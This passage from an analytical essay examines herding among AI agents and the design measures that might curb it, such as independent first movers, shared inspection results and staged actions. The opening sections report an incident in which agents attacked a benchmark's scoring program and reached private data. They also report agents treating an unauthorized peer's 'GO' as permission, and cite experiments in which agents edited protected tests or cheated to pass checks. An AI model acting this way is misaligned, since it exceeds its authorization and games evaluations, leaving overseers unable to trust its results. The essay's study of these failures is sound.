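This resembles the quiet spell followed by a rush in some models of strategic delay. But in those models, followers see only that someone has acted and have to infer why. The agents on the board could read the discovery itself and see that another agent had reproduced it. This gave them direct evidence that the attack could work, so they did not need to infer that from others' participation.

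The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most joined for several reasons. Of the 100, 97 joined to get access to the program that scored the test or information about it, and 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five joined partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. None of the categories covers joining simply because others had joined, so the figures do not show how common that was.

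At least one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue an attack. It acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The more natural reading is that its peers' participation made it easier to justify something it already considered out of bounds, which is closer to conformity than to learning. But the agent could also have meant that their participation was evidence that the attack was worthwhile.

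A few agents saw the same activity and drew the opposite conclusion. One decided that an account was being used maliciously and stayed away. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that called the attack unethical and declined to join. These agents' own judgement still affected what they did, so they were not in a cascade.

### Other explanations for the attack

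Direct communication explains a good deal of the agents' behavior. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including requests, results and assignments. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it thought its next step was unauthorized. Another agent, which had no authority to instruct it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued.

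*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) compared instruction with example in a small experiment prompted by the incident. Agents had to repair software without editing a protected test that correct code could not pass. With a full set of tools, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, never edited the test after learning that a peer had done so. It edited the test in two of seven attempts when a forged message claimed that somebody had authorized the edit. However, its instructions said that a peer's behaviour did not create permission, which may have weakened the effect of the peer's example. With more restricted tools and a prompt that lacked this warning, it did not edit the test in either case.

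The agents also shared a goal. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on such tasks had the same reason to look for a way around the scoring program, and a discovery by one could help them all.

There is also a selection effect. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the 90% who joined were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The board may have given them a justification for something they were already inclined to do.

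Training may have made the agents more willing to follow one another. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training. According to Anderson, it also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was important in making them defer to others. In its technical report, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common over one training run, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. These findings fit OpenAI's explanation, but they do not show how much less often agents would have joined without multi-agent training.

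Finally, the agents may have had similar dispositions. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents in teams of three and gave each a coding task that it could not complete honestly. A scripted teammate admitted to cheating, reported the problem honestly or stayed silent. Every GPT-5.6 Sol agent cheated in all three conditions, and none read the teammate's message. Anyone who saw only the agents' actions could have concluded that they had copied the teammate that cheated.

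Across the seven models, the cheating teammate raised the cheating rate only from 62.9% to 66.2%, but the models differed widely. Two Claude models never cheated and two others nearly always did, so the teammate could hardly change their behavior. DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with one that admitted cheating and 45% with an honest one. Some agents that cheated described it as "the team norm" after hearing from one teammate.

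Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a much stronger effect when agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. The agents wrote code that was checked by several tests, one of them faulty, and their instructions forbade cheating to pass the faulty one. In teams running GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

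Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission to cheat and a method for doing it. It also shows them what the system will accept. In a separate test, none of the agents cheated when they had no earlier work to see, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail. Those agents had seen no cheat to copy, so they may have learned from the failures that honest work would not pass. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

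These experiments make it plausible that peers influenced some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a shared goal and direct communication explain most of the reasons the agents gave. The attack record also has no comparison group of similar agents that had the same information but could not see others joining, so it cannot show how many of the attackers would have stayed out if they had not known that their peers were taking part.

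### How the records compare with the theory

| Condition for informational herding | Wikis | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have private evidence about the right action | Hardly, for names and wording | To some extent, but they shared much of it on the board |
| Each agent decides for itself | Yes, though agents also gave one another advice | Partly, since some followed assignments |
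| Agents treat peers' actions as evidence | Unclear, and recent visibility explains most choices | Possibly, but they also had messages and results |
| The action is irreversible | No | Partly, since agents could stop but could not undo access to private data |

Agents in the wiki incident also chose which answers to submit, and that choice would suit the theory better. The test questions had correct answers, which agents could search for themselves as well as read in others' posts. De Marzo and colleagues studied where agents wrote and what they called things, but not whether agents submitted a posted answer when their own search pointed to a different one. Such cases would show directly whether agents gave their peers' answers more weight than their own evidence.

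### Copied deletions, payments and releases

None of these accounts describes deployed agents copying one another's deletions, payments or software releases. Anderson discusses two other incidents that involved several agents, but neither involved this kind of copying. In one, copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 communicated through public code repositories to coordinate during a security test. In the other, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and instructed Claude agents to carry them out.

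The deletion of PocketOS's database is not an example of herding either, because it involved a single agent with no peers to follow. Even if agents at ten companies deleted databases in the same week, a shared model or a badly designed tool would be a more likely cause than herding, unless some of the agents could see what the others had done.

To show that one agent's deletion led to another's, an investigator would need to know what the second agent had found on its own, what it could see of the first agent's action, and what similar agents did when they could not see it. Ordinary logs of deletions and payments may contain none of this. The wiki record includes what agents could see, but only because the software stored every version of each page and the wiki's operator and four researchers preserved those versions. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that deployed agents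 do not copy one another's irreversible actions.

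## Which design choices change the outcome

A company that runs the whole storage fleet can control what its agents see, when they act, how much harm a mistake does and which models they run. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume the original fleet of a hundred agents acting in a fixed order.

### Letting some agents decide unseen

A cascade starts early because the second agent already reacts to the first. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied a direct remedy, making some agents decide early as "guinea pigs". In the storage fleet, the first k agents would act on their own inspections without reading the log, and the other 100 − k would then see everything.

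Each guinea pig earns 0.05 on average, the same as an agent working alone. If L(k) is the average payoff of a late agent after k guinea pigs, the fleet earns about

0.05k + (100 − k) × L(k).

More guinea pigs raise L(k) but leave fewer agents to benefit from it.

| Guinea pigs | Average payoff of a late agent | Average payoff of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
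| 11 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 17 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The best number is 17, though anything from 11 to 25 does nearly as well. With 17, the fleet correctly deletes 91 volumes if the rule is sound, compared with 62 under the ordinary log. If the rule is mistaken, it loses 7 volumes on average instead of 12, but at least one of the 17 will almost certainly misjudge its volume and delete it. Under the ordinary log, a mistaken rule has a 70% chance of destroying nothing, because the first agent refrains and everyone copies it.

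*How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) finds that the best number of agents who follow their own signals grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so larger fleets need a smaller share of them. A fleet of a thousand storage agents would need 39.

Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016) found in *Multi-Issue Social Learning* that several successive groups of guinea pigs can do better than one. With equal stakes, a signal precision of 0.6 and a hundred agents, the best single group had 30 members, and 79% of all agents chose correctly. Successive groups of 21, whose members saw the choices of earlier groups but not each other's, raised this to 81%. If the first group is almost evenly split, the second adds more independent evidence before anyone starts copying.

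Guinea pigs also have to go first, which a company can't guarantee if its agents act whenever a task arrives. Bahar and colleagues propose picking a small group of agents who see everyone outside it, while everyone else sees only that group. Most early agents then see nobody, so the first member of the small group to act sees many independent choices, and later agents copy its choice. In simulations with a thousand agents and a signal precision of 0.7, this raised the share of correct choices from 84% to 97%. The simulated agents were simple programs that followed the majority, counting their own signal as one vote.

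### Telling agents to rely on their own evidence for longer

*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) works out what a planner should do if it cares about later agents and can tell each agent how to respond to its evidence. The planner should generally not hide the log of earlier actions, because that wastes information. Under a condition that many common signal distributions meet, it should instead have agents lean against whichever action looks better, because later agents learn more from an unpopular choice.

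In one example, a professor chooses between two kinds of research and a student then does the same. A selfish professor ignores their own signal whenever the initial belief in one kind is below 1/3, while a professor who cares only about the student ignores it only when that belief is below 1/5. Caring about later agents therefore makes cascades rarer but does not eliminate them, because at some point another agent's evidence is worth less than the mistake that agent might make.

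The storage fleet could use a simple rule of this kind, in which each agent acts on its own inspection until either deletions or refusals lead by five, and all later agents copy the leading action. On average, about 12 agents act before the lead reaches five. The rule does better than 17 guinea pigs because it stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it is mixed.

However, it can require an agent to delete its volume when the probability that the rule is sound is only 7%. This happens when refusals lead by four and the next agent's inspection is favourable.

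Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied a similar idea to agents in which a language model reads a text and a separate program uses Bayes' rule to update a belief and choose an action. They proved that a sequence of these agents eventually herds, even if agents share a limited number of their private observations. They then treated the start of herding as a stopping problem, in which a controller decides when the agents should stop revealing their observations and herd. Revealing observations improves the group's estimate but reduces privacy. Under certain assumptions, the best policy depends on whether the belief has crossed a threshold. This also holds when the agents are independent and the controller has to offer them incentives.

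Jain and Krishnamurthy demonstrated the method on hate speech and product reviews, with models including Llama, Mistral and ChatGPT. It is one of the few controls for herding tried with language models. However, a separate program did the Bayesian reasoning, so the tests don't show that models that weigh the log themselves would herd the same way or respond to the same threshold.

### Sharing evidence as well as actions

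An agent should be able to report a favourable inspection without deleting the volume. If the log included every inspection result, agents could still see later evidence after a cascade began. The table compares this arrangement with the others. Its last column assumes a 0.7 probability that a single reading determines all the inspections, as may happen with copies of one model.

| Arrangement | Correct deletions if the rule is sound | Wrong deletions if it is mistaken | Average payoff, independent errors | Average payoff, shared errors |
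|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | 62 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 17 guinea pigs, then the log | 91 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Own inspection until one side leads by five | 95 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Log of actions and inspection results | 97 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Sharing results is the best of these, but none of them does much about shared errors.

An experiment with people suggests that a log should show both evidence and actions. In *Learning Through Imitation*, groups of eight spent 20 rounds guessing which of two urns they had. Each participant received a new signal every round, correct 60% of the time. Some groups saw everyone's signals, while others also saw everyone's earlier guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, yet participants who saw them did better. They relied on others' guesses mainly when the signals were so nearly balanced that it was hard to see which urn they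 favoured, so they probably benefited from other people's counting.

Participants who saw others' guesses but not others' signals also did better than participants who saw neither. Larger groups did better when everyone's signals were visible, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four when only guesses were visible. The benefit of seeing guesses may not carry over to a fleet of agents, because participants could change their guess every round and because software can count a log without error.

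Even a little communication can help. Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian proved in *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) that if each agent can ask its immediate predecessor one yes-or-no question, a long enough line of agents can learn the truth. In the storage fleet, suppose the first two agents delete, so the third deletes regardless of what its inspection shows. The fourth has an unfavourable inspection and asks whether the third's was favourable. If the answer is no, the fourth agent's belief falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and it does not delete. The full proof needs questions designed to pass information down the line, and it assumes that answers are honest and that asking uses no time or resources.

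Models are more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when it comes with a reason than when it comes with a claim of certainty. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested how 23 open models responded when four peers gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers. Adding a short reason raised this to 24.9%, while adding a claim of certainty lowered it to 18.6%. Because reasons can spread mistakes, it would be safer for agents to publish something others can check, such as the name of the scheduled job they looked for.

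The log should also record refusals, because two deletions mean something very different if 18 other agents looked and declined to delete. Recording the precision of each agent's evidence is useful too, but it does not prevent cascades. In the model in *Steering the Herd* (2025), agents see the actions and signal precision of everyone before them, and cascades still form.

### Labelling reports by model

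If an agent knows which model wrote each report, it can give less weight to agreement among copies. Language models may instead give it more weight. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time. With labels, they switched 16.7% of the time when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6% when the peers belonged to another, on average across three kinds of label.

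Labels that named the peers' model family had a similar effect, at 16.4% and 6.9%, though the increase for the model's own family was not statistically significant. Meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" reduced trust in outsiders even more. A correct dissenter from another group raised the model's agreement with a wrong majority from its own group to 21.4%.

The models therefore gave the most weight to the peers most likely to share their errors. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect. A safer design might leave the labels out of the agents' prompts and have an ordinary program use them to weight the reports. Soffer and colleagues did not test this design. The majorities in their experiments were always wrong, so the results don't show how labels affect accuracy when peers are often right.

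### Appointing a first mover

In the example with two agents and two days, the company can end the waiting standoff by requiring one agent to decide today from its own inspection and the other to decide tomorrow. If the first agent doesn't act, the second then knows the reason was an unfavourable inspection and not a choice to wait.

| | Either agent, free to wait | Obliged first mover | Second agent |
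|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes if the rule is sound | 36% | 70% | 49% |
| Deletes if the rule is mistaken | 13% | 30% | 9% |
| Average payoff | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The first mover earns no less than it did in the standoff, and the second agent earns nearly three times as much. But the first mover's volume is more than three times as likely as the second's to be wrongly deleted. If the volumes belong to different customers, one customer bears most of the risk while the other gets the benefit.

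Drawing the order at random would give each customer an expected payoff of about 0.09. The company should make the draw itself and tell each agent its place, because copies of one model may make the same "random" choice. It could also start with the volume that would do the least harm if lost.

Staggered deadlines work better than a common one. In a fleet of a hundred agents, requiring 17 to decide today and the other 83 tomorrow would raise the average payoff from 0.05 to 0.34, even with tomorrow's payoffs multiplied by 0.9. The two-day example already has a common deadline, and the agents still wait. Moving that deadline to today would stop the waiting, but neither agent would learn anything from the other.

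A company can give such orders to its own agents, but not to other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between systems run by one organisation, systems with shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step from the first to the third, more of the controls depend on agreements or infrastructure that no single organisation is in charge of.

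Economists have studied how a planner could persuade independent agents to explore. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, derived the best policy for disclosing what earlier agents learned. In Che and Hörner's *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), a recommendation system sometimes recommends a product to early users more strongly than the evidence justifies, so that enough of them try it. Schoenebeck and colleagues call it "philosophically troubling" to show people a reduced or distorted history, because those people have to trust that the designer means well. When actions are irreversible, a recommendation that the evidence didn't support could also permanently harm the early users.

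### Limiting damage while learning from it

The measures so far help agents make better use of their inspections. A company can also limit how many agents act before it sees the outcomes, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement.

Suppose the result of every deletion becomes clear overnight. The company lets four agents decide from their own inspections and holds back the other 96 until the next morning. If any of the four deletes safely, the rule is sound and everyone else can delete. If a deletion destroys needed data, or if all four refrain, everyone else refrains. The expected number of correct deletions if the rule is sound is

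0.7 × 4 + (1 − 0.3⁴) × 96 ≈ 98.

If the rule is mistaken, the fleet loses 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 volumes on average and never more than four. Ignoring any loss from the overnight delay, the average payoff is 0.48, higher than in any of the earlier arrangements. When the agents make the same errors, the average payoff is 0.38, compared with 0.17 for sharing inspection results, because a hundred copies may all misread the same label but can't all mistake a stopped service for a working one.

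Staged software releases work the same way, with a few servers getting the new version first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends testing agents in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, partly because agents can reinforce one another's errors and similar models can fail on the same inputs.

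The approach depends on mistakes becoming visible in time, and a reversible first step can help with that. If an agent takes a volume offline but keeps the data, any service that needs the volume will fail, and someone can bring the volume back. Scheduling the deletion for next month gives people time to object, but if the volume stays online until then, nothing fails and nobody learns whether a service needs it. A reversible step also makes agents more willing to act on their own inspections, so other agents can learn more from their actions.

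How much the company learns from a month without complaints depends on why the volumes might be needed. If a yearly job might need a volume, a month offline without complaint raises the odds that the rule is sound by a factor of only 12/11, or about 1.09. If a hundred volumes serve a hundred separate yearly jobs with independent dates, the factor is (12/11)^100, or about 6,000. If they all serve the same yearly job, the factor is still about 1.09.

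Dividing the fleet into ten groups of ten, each with its own log, also limits damage. If inspections are independent, a mistaken rule has almost no chance of setting off a cascade of deletions in all ten groups. However, the average loss rises slightly, from 12 volumes to 13, and there is a 70% chance that at least one group goes wrong. Splitting the log therefore replaces a small chance of a very large loss with frequent smaller losses. Most of this protection disappears if all the groups run the same model and misread the evidence in the same way.

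### Changing who sees whom

Tests on language-model agents suggest that how much agents should see of each other's choices depends on the task. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten identical agents played six games of 20 rounds each. All agents received a brief summary of the group's last result, and the researchers varied how many of the others' past choices each could see.

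Seeing more of what other agents did helped, or made no clear difference, when individual and group interests were broadly aligned, for example when one agent's trial of an unknown option informed everyone. It did harm when agents could benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves, or when too many chose the same place. In one such game, the group did best when agents saw none of the others' choices.

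The researchers then rearranged the connections without changing their number. This hardly affected the outcome in the aligned games. In the others, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, because harmful behaviour became entrenched within each cluster. A company that splits its agents into groups to contain mistakes should therefore check whether they compete for a shared resource.

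Separate storage volumes are closest to the aligned games, since one agent's deletion does not harm the others. A shared budget or a crowded server is closer to the harmful cases. All the agents ran one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and could change their choices every round, so the experiment does not show how visibility affects irreversible actions.

### Mixing models and evidence

If mixing models lowered the error correlation from 0.7 to 0.4, roughly the difference measured between copies of one model and different models, the benefit of sharing inspection results would rise from 0.17 to 0.30.

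Giving agents different evidence could have a similar effect. One agent could search for scheduled jobs, another could look at backups, and a third could ask the team that created the volume. But some sources or models will be less reliable than others, and independence may not make up for much worse evidence.

### Telling agents to resist their peers

Telling agents not to follow the crowd is a poor general remedy for herding because it can also make them less likely to accept correct answers from their peers. Hussain and Nielbo measured resistance (how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong) and receptivity (how often it accepted a correct answer from its peers after making a mistake). Across the five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, gains in resistance came with losses in receptivity.

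Of the published prompts Hussain and Nielbo tested, the strongest, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would improve accuracy only if agents were right and faced wrong peers at least about twice as often as they were wrong and faced right peers. In a prompt of their own, Hussain and Nielbo told models to judge the answers on their merits, but this also raised resistance and lowered receptivity.

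Unequal stakes change the calculation. When a storage agent's peers favour deletion, giving in to them loses 2 if they are wrong, while resisting them forgoes only 1 if they are right. If the MMLU rates carried over, Reflection would break even when agents faced wrong peers about as often as correct ones. This suggests telling agents to be sceptical when peers want to delete but receptive when they warn against it, though Hussain and Nielbo did not test this instruction.

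Asking models to work through a question before answering was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where models can often derive the answer, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. The method brought no clear improvement in subjects that rely on recall. On a harder science test and a test of obscure facts, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up information or using a tool would help more widely, but they have not tested this. A storage agent would do this by checking for jobs that use the volume before reading the log.

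Appointing an agent to disagree does not replace evidence. With one correct dissenter, models abandoned 15.3% of their correct MMLU answers, down from 22.8%. A prompt that introduced a dissenter with a different wrong answer did not reliably help.

### What has been tested on AI agents

Researchers have tested several of these measures on language models, but mostly with questions or games and not with irreversible actions.

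| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Guinea pigs and restricted logs | Theory and simulations with simple programs |
| Sharing evidence as well as actions | Theory and an experiment with people |
| Labelling peers by model | Tests on 12 language models, with harmful side effects |
| A threshold for when herding may begin | Theory and tests on language models connected to a Bayesian program |
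| Appointed first movers and staggered deadlines | Theory |
| Recoverable deletion and limits on early actions | Calculation, and established practice in software, but no test of their effect on herding |
| Changing who sees whom | Tests on one small language model |
| Mixing models | Measurements of shared errors, but not of irreversible actions |
| Instructions to resist peers | Tests on 23 language models, with a cost in receptivity |

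### Where the measures conflict

Hiding peers' actions preserves independent evidence, but it can also keep agents from seeing that an action caused harm. Suppose the rule is mistaken and everyone can see immediately when a deletion destroys needed data. If the agents act in turn and watch one another, they lose at most one volume. If 17 agents act without seeing anything, they lose five on average, because they repeat a mistake that another agent has already made. A company could avoid this by hiding its agents' choices but immediately passing on reports of harm.

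Letting reports of harm stop other agents creates a different risk, since one false alarm could stop the whole fleet. Reports should therefore include something others can verify, such as the name of the failed service. A pause while someone checks is also easier to reverse than a deletion.

Limiting early actions conflicts with letting agents choose when to act. Agents that know they will soon see the results of others' deletions have more reason to wait. If the company allows four deletions on the first day but relies on volunteers, there may be none, so it needs to assign the four itself.

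Making agents more independent can make them worse at correcting one another. An agent strongly instructed to trust its own evidence is useful early on, because its action reveals what it found. But the same instruction makes it less likely to follow better evidence once that becomes available. The company could tell the first agents to decide for themselves and later ones to act on the combined evidence.
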